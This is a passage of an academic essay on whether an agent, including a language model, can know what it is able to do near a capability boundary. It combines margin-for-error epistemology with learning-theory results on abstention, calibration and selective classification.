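Carter and Shepherd, in *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, agree that intentional action requires control but deny that control requires knowledge. They suspect that the definition is circular, because it requires the agent to exercise know-how, which is naturally explained in terms of control. In their version of the Artemis example, she picks one of ten real deer and hits it with a skilful shot, but invisible force fields would have deflected her arrow from any of the other nine. Because she could so easily have missed, she does not know she is shooting a deer, yet her shot seems fully controlled.

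One could reply that she does know, since not everyone thinks this sort of luck rules out knowledge. The evidence from sport in Shepherd and Carter (2023), *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, avoids that dispute. The golfer Justin Rose led the PGA Tour one season by holing 43% of his putts from 10 to 15 feet. When he holes one, he does so by skill, but he hardly knows as he strikes the ball that he is holing it, because he misses more often than not. They make the same point about Albert Pujols, a baseball player who got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat in 2003, when the average was 26%. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is. Unlike the Sisyphus example, theirs needs no gradual change, because every attempt carries a risk of failure.

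This is a strong objection to the Epistemic Condition, but it does not apply to knowledge of one's ability. If the competence threshold is 0.35, Rose can know that he *can* hole such putts without knowing that he is holing this one. A record of 150 putts would have a standard error of about four percentage points, which puts 0.35 two standard errors below his success rate. His chance of missing is a reason to doubt that he is holing this putt, but not that he can hole such putts, since having that ability is compatible with missing some of them.

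Pavese has elsewhere defended a principle closer to a judgment of ability, on which an agent who acts intentionally need only know that what they are doing is sufficiently likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter object with two basketball players. Ticha has a 50% chance of making a shot but believes that her chance is about 25%, and she makes it. Marcus makes about 35% of his shots but believes that each one will go in. Shepherd and Carter argue that both sometimes score intentionally despite being wrong about their chances. If being able to make a shot requires at least a 40% chance of success, Ticha is able to make hers but would deny it, while Marcus is not able to make his but would claim that he was. Their mistakes are not due to being close to a boundary, and an agent does not need an accurate self-model to use an ability.

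### When finding out changes the answer

Peacocke also argues that an agent who asks herself whether she is doing something may affect whether she is doing it, because attending to an action can make it more likely to succeed, especially when one is learning a skill. Williamson's argument, by contrast, assumes that the woman does not become colder or warmer by considering whether she feels cold. Piñeros Glasscock replies that attention can also do harm, as when someone concentrates on not being awkward. His main answer is that Sisyphus already pays full attention in every case, so attention cannot guarantee that he knows what he is doing.

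With ability, the inquiry comes before the attempt, but it can still affect the outcome. A climber who studies a wall to decide whether she can climb it may find a better sequence of moves, and a language model that considers whether it can multiply two numbers may find a better way to set out the partial products. Either may then be more likely to succeed. The argument about ability still holds, because every case in its series includes the same self-assessment, and the hardest task the agent can do after assessing itself is still next to a harder one in the series. Peacocke's point matters more for measurement. If an agent succeeds more often after assessing itself, its verdicts should not be checked against its success rate on attempts made without self-assessment. The protocol should therefore specify whether the agent judges itself first.

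### From "I am doing it" to "I could do it"

Before Anscombe's director has given any orders, he cannot judge whether he could get a house built from knowledge of what he is bringing about, because he is not yet bringing anything about. He has to know whether the workers are obedient and competent, and he would not have learned that by giving orders anyway. Anyone who judges an ability beforehand is in the same position, so the defence of practical knowledge as a special source does not help them, and Piñeros Glasscock's point about outside conditions applies in full.

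A person can also know what he is doing while he does it without having known beforehand that he would be able to. Beddor and Pavese discuss a patient whose doctor says that a paralysing drug will wear off at noon. The doctor has read the wrong charts but happens to be right. Before noon, the patient does not know that he will be able to clench his fist. At noon he clenches it, feels himself doing so, and knows that he is clenching it, but he gains this knowledge too late for a competence judgment.

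"I am doing it" can also be true when "I can do it" is false. The pedestrian was crossing the road even though the truck stopped the crossing halfway, but ability as defined here depends on how often attempts succeed. A runner may know that she is running a marathon even though she has little chance of finishing it.

When no action is under way, the agent has to rely on other evidence, chiefly how similar tasks have gone. Carter and Shepherd describe a climber, Jim, who believes he can get up a wall by any of three routes, although two of them require moves he would rarely manage. If he holds all three beliefs on the same grounds, the true one is true by luck. They also describe a skilled baseball hitter, Ichiro, who faces an underhand pitcher for the first time. He has no opinion about whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and hits the first pitch. He had the ability all along,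 but his experience was with overhand pitching, and he could not tell how far it applied.

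## From generalization error to a band of unreliable verdicts

An agent that judges its ability from past attempts, as Ichiro had to, is generalizing from examples. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies when such generalization succeeds. Its theorems concern learned predictors in general, so applying them here is a reconstruction, with tasks as the inputs and the self-model as the predictor.

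A learned predictor nearly always has some *generalization error*, which is its average error on inputs drawn from some distribution but not seen in training. A learned self-model is often unreliable near the capability boundary, but this doesn't follow from its generalization error alone, because the errors could be concentrated elsewhere.

### If the self-model is never far wrong

Let p(x) be the success probability at task x, q(x) the self-model's estimate of it, and t the competence threshold. Suppose that the estimate is off by at most e on *every* task, and that the agent follows a cautious rule. It judges "I can" only if q(x) is at least t + e, judges "I cannot" only if q(x) is below t − e, and otherwise gives no verdict. Two things follow:

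1. If q(x) is at least t + e, then p(x) is at least q(x) − e, which is at least t. So every "I can" is correct.
2. If p(x) is at least t + 2e, then q(x) is at least p(x) − e, which is at least t + e. So every such task receives the verdict "I can".

The same reasoning in the other direction shows that every "I cannot" is correct and that every task with p(x) below t − 2e receives that verdict. The agent is able to do the tasks between t and t + 2e, but it may give no verdict on them if its estimates are too low. It cannot fix this by relaxing the rule, because if it said "I can" when its estimate was slightly below t + e, the true probability might be slightly below t.

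With a threshold of 0.9 and a maximum error of 0.03, the agent says "I can" from an estimate of 0.93 upwards. Every task with a success probability of at least 0.96 is sure to get that verdict, and every task below 0.84 is sure to get "I cannot". For the model with the gradual boundary in the earlier table, this gives:

| Digits in each number | Success probability | Possible estimates | Verdict |
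|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 | "I can" |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 | "I can" or none |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 | "I cannot" or none |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.76 | "I cannot" |

A high threshold leaves little room for error. If e were 0.06, then t + 2e would be 1.02, and the agent might give no verdict even on a task at which it never fails. If e were above 0.1, the agent could never say "I can", because no estimate can exceed 1.

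The model with the sharp boundary has no borderline band under these assumptions, because its success probability never lies between 0.84 and 0.96. But to stay within 0.03 of the truth, the self-model's estimate must fall from at least 0.96 to at most 0.04 between seven and eight digits. Assuming a uniform bound here therefore amounts to assuming that the self-model already places the boundary correctly between seven and eight digits.

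### What an average error leaves open

Learning theory usually bounds the average error rather than giving a uniform bound. This limits how often large errors occur, but not where they occur. Markov's inequality states that if the average error is E, errors of size a or more occur on at most a fraction E/a of inputs. An average error of 0.05 therefore allows errors of 0.2 or more on up to 25% of tasks, or a completely wrong self-model, with an error of 1, on up to 5%.

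Three self-models could all have an average error of 0.05:

- One estimates 0.2 instead of 0 for the hardest quarter of all tasks and is exactly right about the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, it never gives a wrong verdict.
- Another is off by 0.2 on the quarter of tasks closest to the boundary, and many of its verdicts there are wrong.
- A third is certain of success on one task in twenty at which the agent always fails. These tasks might be scattered among the easy ones and share only some odd pattern of digits.

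Only the second has the kind of borderline band that the margin-for-error argument describes. Staying away from the boundary would not protect the third, just as it would not protect Nora with her faulty schedule.

The informal argument is partly right. If the agent says "I can" whenever its estimate is at least t, a wrong verdict requires an error at least as large as the distance between p(x) and t, so small errors can produce wrong verdicts only near the boundary. But the average error does not show that all the errors are small.

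An average also depends on which tasks go into it. If only 2% of the test tasks lie near the boundary, a self-model could be off by 1 on each of them and add only 0.02 to its average error. For this reason, statisticians distinguish guarantees that hold on average over all cases from conditional guarantees, which hold for each kind of case.

Further assumptions, such as smoothness, can close the gap. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1, and neither p nor q changes by more than L per unit of difficulty. The difference between p and q can then shrink by at most 2L per unit, so if the self-model is off by a at some task, it must also be off by nearly a at neighbouring tasks. The area under a graph of the error against difficulty therefore includes at least a triangle of height a and base a/L, which contributes a²/(2L) to the average. So, except close to the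 ends of the scale, no single error can exceed the square root of 2LE.

This bound is weak unless the average error is tiny. With L = 2 and an average error of 0.05, it allows single errors of up to 0.45. To guarantee that no error exceeds 0.03, the average would have to be about 0.0002. The bound is useless for a sharp boundary, where L is enormous. The assumption that the self-model is smooth resembles Srinivasan's hypothesis that people are disposed to believe the same of very similar cases, but the bound also requires the ability itself to change smoothly.

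Another way to get a uniform bound is to test every task. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives ln(2/δ)/(2e²) as a sufficient number of independent trials to estimate one unknown probability to within e, with a chance of failure of at most δ. For e = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,050 attempts at a single task. For 100 tasks, about 4,600 attempts at each, or 460,000 in total, would be enough to bring all the estimates within 0.03 with the same overall chance of failure. (The formula covers any probability. If p were known in advance to be near 0.9, about 400 attempts at a single task would be enough instead of 2,050.) This testing gives the agent a good record of the 100 tasks, but the agent has not generalized to any others.

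### One scale of difficulty

The remaining option is to assume that the boundary has a simple form. Suppose again that tasks lie on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. The learner knows that the agent can do every task up to some boundary and none beyond it, but doesn't know where the boundary is. Someone draws n tasks at random and correctly labels each one "can" or "cannot". The learner then knows that the boundary lies between the hardest task labelled "can" and the easiest labelled "cannot".

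This gap is about 2/(n + 1) wide on average, provided the boundary is not close to either end of the scale. The n tasks divide the scale into n + 1 intervals with an average length of 1/(n + 1), but the boundary is more likely to fall into a long interval than a short one, which doubles the expected length of the interval containing it. With 99 labelled tasks, the expected gap is 0.02, and in about 4% of samples it is wider than 0.05.

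A boundary anywhere in the gap fits all the labels equally well. If the learner places its boundary in the middle, its generalization error will average only about 0.5% of all tasks, and all of its errors will fall inside the gap, next to the boundary. The borderline band exists because of the assumption that one number describes the whole ability. More data narrow the band but never close it. A learner that can choose which tasks to have labelled can halve the gap with each one, so ten well-chosen tasks reduce it to about 0.001.

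The labels were correct by assumption, which single attempts cannot ensure when the boundary is gradual.

### The region of disagreement

In this example, rules that fit all the data disagree only inside the gap. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, extend the idea to any class of rules. They assume that the class contains the true rule and that the labels are all correct. The *version space* is the set of rules that classify every training example correctly. The *region of disagreement* is the set of tasks that at least two of these rules classify differently.

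Their strategy is to give a verdict only outside this region. The true rule fits the data and so belongs to the version space, which means that a verdict is correct whenever all the rules in the version space agree on it. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no strategy that is certain never to err can give more verdicts. If a strategy gives the verdict "can" on a task in the region, some rule that fits the same data classifies the task as "cannot", and that rule might be the true one. To test whether a task lies in the region, one can try to fit the training data together with that task, labelled first as "can" and then as "cannot". The task lies in the region if both attempts succeed.

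Guaranteeing that each verdict is correct can take many more examples than guaranteeing a low average error. Suppose there are 100 candidate rules and 5,000 examples. With 95% probability, any rule that fits the examples is wrong on at most 0.15% of tasks, and El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy gives a guaranteed verdict on at least 98.5%. With a million candidate rules and at least as many possible tasks, the bound on the average error rises only to 0.34%, but the other bound no longer guarantees a verdict on any task. The bound on the average error grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, whereas the share of tasks without a guaranteed verdict can grow in proportion to the number itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes of rules, no strategy that guarantees its verdicts can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

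Their negative result for linear classifiers is starker, because every untried task can stay in the region of disagreement however many examples the learner has. Suppose each task has two measurable features, so that it is a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the tasks the agent can do from those it cannot. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the tasks on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line running between them. The rules that fit the data are sure to agree on "can" only inside the polygon whose corners are the examples labelled "can". These corners lie on a curved arc, so any untried task on the same arc is outside the polygon. Some line then separates that task from the examples around it without misclassifying any of them, so the rules disagree about it.

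Even so, the learner's average error is low. According to a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener cite, any line that fits 10,000 examples has an error below 0.7%, with 95% probability. So an agent's verdicts could be at least 99.3% accurate even if none of them is guaranteed to be correct.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for linear rules and any sample with no example exactly on the true boundary, the rules that fit the data disagree in a strip on either side of that boundary. This is much closer to what the informal argument needs than anything that follows from an average. But the strip is only the minimum extent of the region of disagreement, and the two arcs show how far beyond it the region can reach.

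Balcan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from one mixture of tasks and then faces another. A guaranteed verdict stays correct, because the guarantee concerns the individual task and not the mixture, but the share of tasks with a guaranteed verdict changes. Suppose the one-dimensional learner has a gap of 0.02 around a boundary at 0.7. Then 2% of questions fall in the gap if people ask about tasks from the whole scale, and 20% do if they ask only about tasks between 0.65 and 0.75. People probably have more reason to ask whether an agent can do a task when the answer is not obvious, so real users' questions may well resemble the second case.

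### Many dimensions and irregular boundaries

Tasks usually differ in more than one respect. A multiplication problem can have longer numbers, more carries or fewer zeros. Suppose the learner assumes only that making a task harder in some respect never makes the agent more able to do it. The learner can then guarantee a "can" verdict only if the agent has succeeded at a task at least as hard in every respect, and a "cannot" verdict only if the agent has failed at a task at least as easy in every respect.

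If tasks vary in difficulty in only one respect, this is the one-dimensional learner again, and nearly every task gets a verdict. If they vary in d independent respects, a randomly chosen past task has only a 1 in 2^d chance of being at least as hard as a new one in all of them. For d = 20, that is about one in a million. After 1,000 labelled tasks, past successes and failures together could guarantee a verdict on at most 0.2% of new tasks, because almost every new task is harder than each past one in some respects and easier in others. The other 99.8% are in the region of disagreement, including many far from the boundary.

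Linear rules give more favourable results when tasks are spread less awkwardly than on the two arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that if tasks follow a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in d dimensions, the share without a guaranteed verdict shrinks as the number of examples m grows. Their bound on this share is proportional to (log m)^(d²)/m, with a further factor that depends on how certain one wants to be. For a million examples, this expression is about 0.04 in two dimensions but about 18,000 in three, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The bound may be very loose, so the true share could be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as dimensions are added.

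An irregular boundary causes the same problem even on a single scale. If the agent might fail at any task for reasons unrelated to difficulty, then for every untried task, some rule fits the data and implies that the agent fails at exactly that one. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, note that guarantees become vacuous when the class of possible rules is this flexible. They recover useful guarantees by assigning each rule a complexity and making each guarantee conditional on the true rule not being too complex.

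On a scale of difficulty, for example, one can measure complexity by the number of switches between "can" and "cannot", so a rule with one boundary has one switch. If a task lies between two past successes, a rule on which the agent fails at it has to switch to "cannot", back to "can", and finally to "cannot" again. "Can" is therefore guaranteed there if the true rule has fewer than three switches. For a task between the hardest success and the easiest failure, a rule with a single switch can give either verdict, so no limit on complexity helps unless it excludes the true rule itself. Limiting complexity thus confines the band of unreliable verdicts to the neighbourhood of the boundary again.

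Blum and Saless also allow for a few corrupted examples. Suppose one of the labels may be wrong, perhaps because the agent once succeeded by luck. The mistake might be the hardest success or the easiest failure, so the learner has to fall back on the next-hardest success and the next-easiest failure, and the expected gap doubles to about 4/(n + 1). In general, allowing for b wrong labels multiplies the original expected gap by b + 1.

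When labels are noisy, one can no longer require a rule to fit every example. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that a learner that may abstain can still match the performance of the best rule in its class on the tasks it accepts. Under favourable conditions, the region it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so making the region ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Matching the best rule does not help if that rule describes the agent's ability poorly.

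### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

The idea of a learner that declines to answer is older than these results. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm *reliable* if the program it produces answers "yes" only when the true answer is yes and "no" only when it is no. A program that always answers "I don't know" passes this test, so they also require the algorithm to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability the program answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of cases.

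Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers "I don't know" when the candidates disagree. To keep the number of candidates manageable, a teacher breaks a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. Their example is the concept of a dependent for income tax, which combines simpler concepts such as being someone's child or parent. The learner can identify which part caused an "I don't know" and ask for more help with it. A self-model could work the same way. An agent might learn separately how reliable it is at computing one-digit products, carrying digits and lining up columns, and then trace its doubt about an eight-digit product to the carrying.

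Li and colleagues drop the assumption that tasks arrive at random. In their "knows what it knows" framework, an opponent may choose each question. The learner must either answer to within a given accuracy or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome, possibly with noise. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the chance of failure small and say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

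Their motivating example shows what a learner gains by separating what it knows from what it has guessed. An agent has to find the cheapest path through a network whose costs follow an unknown formula. After taking a path that costs 13, it could guess a formula that fits the costs it has seen, conclude that this path is the cheapest, and take it forever, even though another path costs 12. An agent that works out which costs its data determine will see that part of the other path's cost is still unknown, and will try that path.

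If there are finitely many candidate rules, the learner can keep all of them and say "I don't know" whenever they disagree. Each time it does, the outcome eliminates at least one candidate, so with N candidates it says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that it can be forced to reach this limit even when the rules are simple thresholds. Suppose the boundary has 100 possible positions and a questioner raises the difficulty one step at a time. Each success rules out only one position, so an agent that must never err may have to say "I don't know" 99 times in a row, even though it then succeeds every time. If the tasks had been drawn at random, the band would have shrunk quickly.

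This is the same kind of series as in the margin-for-error argument, and it is so long because the agent refuses to risk a single error. If the agent may make one mistake, the method of Sayedi and colleagues reduces the worst case from 99 "I don't know" answers to about 14. If it may make seven, it never has to say "I don't know", because it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

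Tolerating an occasional error avoids even more "I don't know" answers when failures do not depend on difficulty. Suppose an agent can do all but one of 1,024 kinds of task and does not know which one it fails at. To be certain never to err, it must say "I don't know" about every untried kind until it identifies the failure, for up to 1,023 rounds. If it says "I can" each time instead, it will be wrong only once.

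Recent work also studies this tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) starts from a one-dimensional learner that abstains on every task in the region of disagreement. A modified version allows more mistakes in order to reduce the expected abstention error by a factor of √(T/log T) over T rounds, which is about 33 for 10,000 rounds. An algorithm in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) combines many weak learners. It ignores any learner that has made a fixed number of mistakes and abstains only when all the remaining learners abstain, which makes it possible to bound mistakes and abstentions separately.

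*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) comes closest to what the informal argument requires. It proves that one of its algorithms has *proper abstention*, meaning it abstains only on inputs where the true probability of a positive label is within a chosen distance γ of 0.5. If a positive label means success and the competence threshold is 0.5, such a learner would withhold its verdict only on tasks whose success probability is within γ of 0.5, so the band would lie at the boundary. But the theorem covers a particular algorithm that chooses which examples to have labelled, and it does not show that a self-model trained in some other way has the same property.

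### Not guaranteed and not known

The region of disagreement and the philosophical margin match best for the one-dimensional learner. Suppose its hardest success is at 0.69, its easiest failure is at 0.71, and it places its boundary at 0.70, while the true boundary is at 0.702. At 0.695 it correctly judges "I can". But if the agent's ability had ended at 0.693, all the labels would have been the same, and the learner would still have judged "I can", this time falsely. If training could easily have produced an agent with that lower limit, the true judgment is unsafe and so, on Williamson's view, is not knowledge.

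Tolerating a small risk of error would hardly narrow this band. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, "I can" is at least 95% likely to be true only in the lowest twentieth of the gap, and "I cannot" only in the highest twentieth. In the remaining 90%, neither verdict is that likely to be true.

In other cases, an agent can know something without having a guarantee of it. Every untried task on El-Yaniv and Wiener's two arcs is in the region of disagreement, but only because some line separates that task from its neighbours. Epistemic safety requires only that the belief could not *easily* have been false. If the true line runs well clear of both arcs and could not easily have been elsewhere, the agent may know that it can do a task. Requiring a guarantee in every case would rule out nearly all knowledge gained from experience. Rivest and Sloan remark that nobody who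 reasons from examples can be completely certain of having learned correctly.

The agent that fails at exactly one kind of task out of 1,024 is harder to classify. After 500 successes, its next "I can" about an untried kind has a 99.8% chance of being true. Many philosophers would compare this to the belief that a lottery ticket will lose, which is very probably true but, in their view, not knowledge. I would not call the verdict unreliable, though, because 99.8% is enough for most practical purposes.

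Distance from the boundary also matters less in learning theory than in Williamson's examples. In the path example of Li and colleagues, the agent can calculate the cost of a step it has never taken by subtracting one known cost from another, however little that step resembles the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener likewise point out that the best rule for abstaining is not a cut-off on the learner's confidence. A common method for linear classifiers abstains on inputs close to the learned boundary, and they improved its performance by never abstaining where all the rules that fit the data agree.

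Agreement among the candidate rules is not enough for knowledge either, because it guarantees a correct verdict only if the true rule is in the class. If the learner assumes a single boundary but the agent fails at some easy tasks, all the candidate rules may agree on "I can" and be wrong. Even when the assumption is true, an agent that merely guessed it would be right partly by luck.

Which verdicts in the region of disagreement count as knowledge depends on which of the rules that fit the data are taken seriously. Blum and Saless's limit on complexity explicitly excludes rules with more than a certain number of switches. This limit plays the role that closeness plays for Williamson. Blum and Saless's theorems do not determine where to set it, but evidence about the agent can help. A limit of one switch is reasonable if the agent has never failed at a task easier than one it could do. If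 it has failed at several such tasks, the limit must be higher, and tasks far from the main boundary may then also lack a guaranteed verdict.

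## Whether probabilities, abstention or a trial run avoid the limit

An agent that cannot tell whether a task is within its ability can give a probability of success (such as 60%), decline to answer, or try the task and see. It does not have to say "I can" or "I cannot".

### Calibrated but uninformative

Forecasts are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks to which it gives a 60% chance. Suppose a model faces 100 multiplication problems. It always solves the 50 with four-digit numbers and never solves the 50 with twelve-digit numbers. If it assigns a 50% chance to every problem, it is perfectly calibrated, because it solves half of them, but its forecasts don't distinguish the problems it can solve from those it can't. Forecasts of 100% for the four-digit problems and 0% for the others would be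 equally well calibrated and far more useful.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a forecaster that always states its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero. The paper also points out that calibration depends on the mix of tasks. If users start sending only twelve-digit problems, the model that always says "50%" will fail all of them.

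That model lacks *discrimination*, which researchers often measure by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Saying "50%" every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the more useful forecasts give an AUROC of 1.

Measures of calibration error can even favor the constant forecast. Suppose a model gives each of 100 tasks a slightly different probability, and all of these probabilities are correct. Each probability can be checked against only one outcome, and a single success or failure always differs from a figure such as 0.6. If the model instead gives every task the average probability, that figure can be checked against all 100 outcomes, so chance matters much less. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), stating the average scores at least as well as stating the true probabilities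 on all earlier measures. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives an example in which a miscalibrated rain forecast is at least as good for every decision as a calibrated one that is always 50%.

Constant forecasts are easy to spot, but the same problem can arise within a more varied set of forecasts. The model with the gradual boundary in the first table has a success probability of 0.95 at five digits and 0.73 at seven. If both lengths are equally common and the model assigns 84% to each, it is calibrated. It also favours success at both lengths, which is the most accurate success-or-failure prediction available. Yet 84% is wrong for both lengths, and with a competence threshold of 0.9 the model is competent at five digits but not at seven. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes a classifier that is likewise calibrated and as accurate as possible, but whose scores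 differ from the true probabilities everywhere.

### The margin around a stated probability

The agent might go further and estimate its probability of success at each task separately. If its estimates can be off by up to 0.05, then with an estimate of 0.60 it can know at best that the probability is between 0.55 and 0.65.

"My success probability is at least 0.9" also has a boundary, so it needs the same margin for error as "I can". If its estimates can be off by up to 0.05, the agent can be sure of this claim only when its estimate is at least 0.95. Reporting the estimate and letting someone else decide whether to assign the task does not remove the problem, because that person still has to compare the estimate with a threshold. They do learn how close the case is, which "I can" would have hidden.

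If the boundary is sharp, "60%" may instead express only how confident the agent is that the task is within its ability. The agent can sincerely report this confidence without being wrong about its ability, so it needs no margin for error, but it also has not claimed that it can do the task.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose something similar for language models, where "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that this is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state. But a model that makes the same carrying error every time could then truthfully express confidence in a wrong product. They call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove.

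### Guarantees for a single task

Some statistical methods give guarantees without assuming anything about how outcomes depend on the task. Suppose an agent predicts how long each task will take and has recorded its errors on 99 past tasks. If 95 of those errors were at most 12 minutes, the agent can promise that its next prediction will be off by at most 12 minutes. Provided the old and new tasks are random draws from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so the promise holds at least 95% of the time.

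This is only an average over tasks. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25. They cite earlier proofs that any method guaranteed to be right with 95% probability for each individual case, whatever the distribution of the data, must give prediction intervals of infinite expected length. The proofs assume that outcomes can be any real number and that the probability of any exact case recurring is zero.

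Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, that the 95% guarantee hold on average within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then occur in at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one subgroup of 10%, they make up only 5% of it. The theorem shows that any method meeting the weaker requirement must produce intervals that are, on average, about as wide as the narrowest ones that achieve 99.5% overall. (The exact bound also allows for methods that sometimes return an empty interval at random.) The theorem again assumes that exact cases never recur, and it applies to methods whose guarantee must hold for every possible distribution.

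Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, comes closer to the question of ability. She considers tasks that end in either success or failure and asks for an interval that contains the success probability itself. The interval need only be right 90% of the time on average over tasks. If exact tasks never recur, its average length has a lower limit that more data cannot reduce. For an agent whose success probability is 0.5 at every task, the limit is 0.9, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For a success probability of 0.9 it is 0.5, and for 0.99 it is 0.05.

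Two different agents can produce the same kind of record. One has an even chance of solving each product. The other always solves half of the products and never solves the rest, with the two halves mixed in no discernible pattern. If each product comes up only once, both records look like a series of coin tosses. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for the probability of success would be right for the first agent but always wrong for the second, whose probability is either 1 or 0 for each product. An agent that can't rule out either possibility needs an interval that allows for both.

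Repeating the same product can rule one of them out, because the second agent always gets the same result on it. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), intervals can become short once the number of attempts well exceeds the square root of the number of possible inputs, because some inputs then recur. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the square root is 9,000, and for pairs of eight-digit numbers it is 90 million.

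Checking forecasts for single tasks is no easier than making them. Some forecasters always give the same forecast for the same input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if exact inputs never recur, no test on finite data can correctly decide whether such a forecaster is calibrated for individual cases.

More modest guarantees are possible if someone chooses in advance which groups matter. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) allows the groups to overlap, so an agent could group products both by length and by number of carries. Its method fits an error limit that varies with the groups a task belongs to. With 10,000 past tasks and ten groups that each contain a tenth of all tasks, a 90% guarantee holds between 90% and 91% of the time in every group, though the upper figure assumes that the errors vary continuously.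 The method also covers chosen shifts in the mixture of tasks, such as one towards eight-digit products.

Within a group, the 90% guarantee again holds only on average. Making the groups ever finer doesn't solve this, because a method with more adjustable terms than past tasks can fit any record and returns an interval that contains every possible value. Gibbs and colleagues can restrain a very flexible method with a penalty, but they then have to give up the exact 90% guarantee and instead estimate how often the interval will contain the true value for a given mixture of tasks.

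Someone also has to decide which group to use for a given task. An agent may solve 20% of all eight-digit products but 60% of those with many zeros. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) connects this choice with the *reference class problem*, a long-standing puzzle about which group an individual's probability should come from. If the agent either always or never solves a given product, its probability of solving that product is 100% or 0%, not 20% or 60%.

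These theorems concern guarantees that assume nothing about how ability varies, so they do not rule out knowledge of a single ability. An agent may have good reason to believe that its ability declines smoothly with length. But its knowledge then depends partly on that assumption, which a calibrated record does not establish.

### When to abstain

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for declining and 0 for a right answer. If the chance of success is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for predicting success and p for predicting failure. So the agent should predict success if p is above 1 − c, predict failure if p is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, it should decline when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, it should always answer,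 because the better prediction never has an expected penalty above 0.5.

A competence judgment is about the agent's ability rather than the next outcome, so the relevant probability is r, the probability that the agent can do the task, given its evidence. One error may also be worse than the other. Suppose the loss is 10 for a false "I can", 2 for a false "I cannot" and 1 for giving no verdict. The expected loss from "I can" is 10(1 − r), which is below 1 if r is above 0.9. The expected loss from "I cannot" is 2r, which is below 1 if r is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, abstaining has the lowest expected loss.

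In the earlier one-dimensional example, the agent's hardest success was at 0.69 and its easiest failure at 0.71. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between them, r falls steadily from 1 to 0 across the gap. The agent should then say "I can" up to 0.692 and "I cannot" from 0.70, and abstain in between, which is two-fifths of the gap. The abstention band depends on the penalties for errors and abstention as well as on what the agent can know.

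Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. Some errors don't affect the decision, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier with c = 0.2 makes the same decision whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it only needs to know on which side of each threshold the probability lies. But the option to abstain creates two boundaries where there used to be one, and if one boundary is at 0.9, an agent that cannot tell whether r is 0.89 or 0.91 does not know whether to abstain.

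Abstaining also means giving up some tasks that would have gone well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. These scores are for answers already given, but a forecast made before the attempt faces the same tradeoff, because it can avoid failures without giving up many successes only if it can tell the two apart.

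### What a wrong choice costs near the boundary

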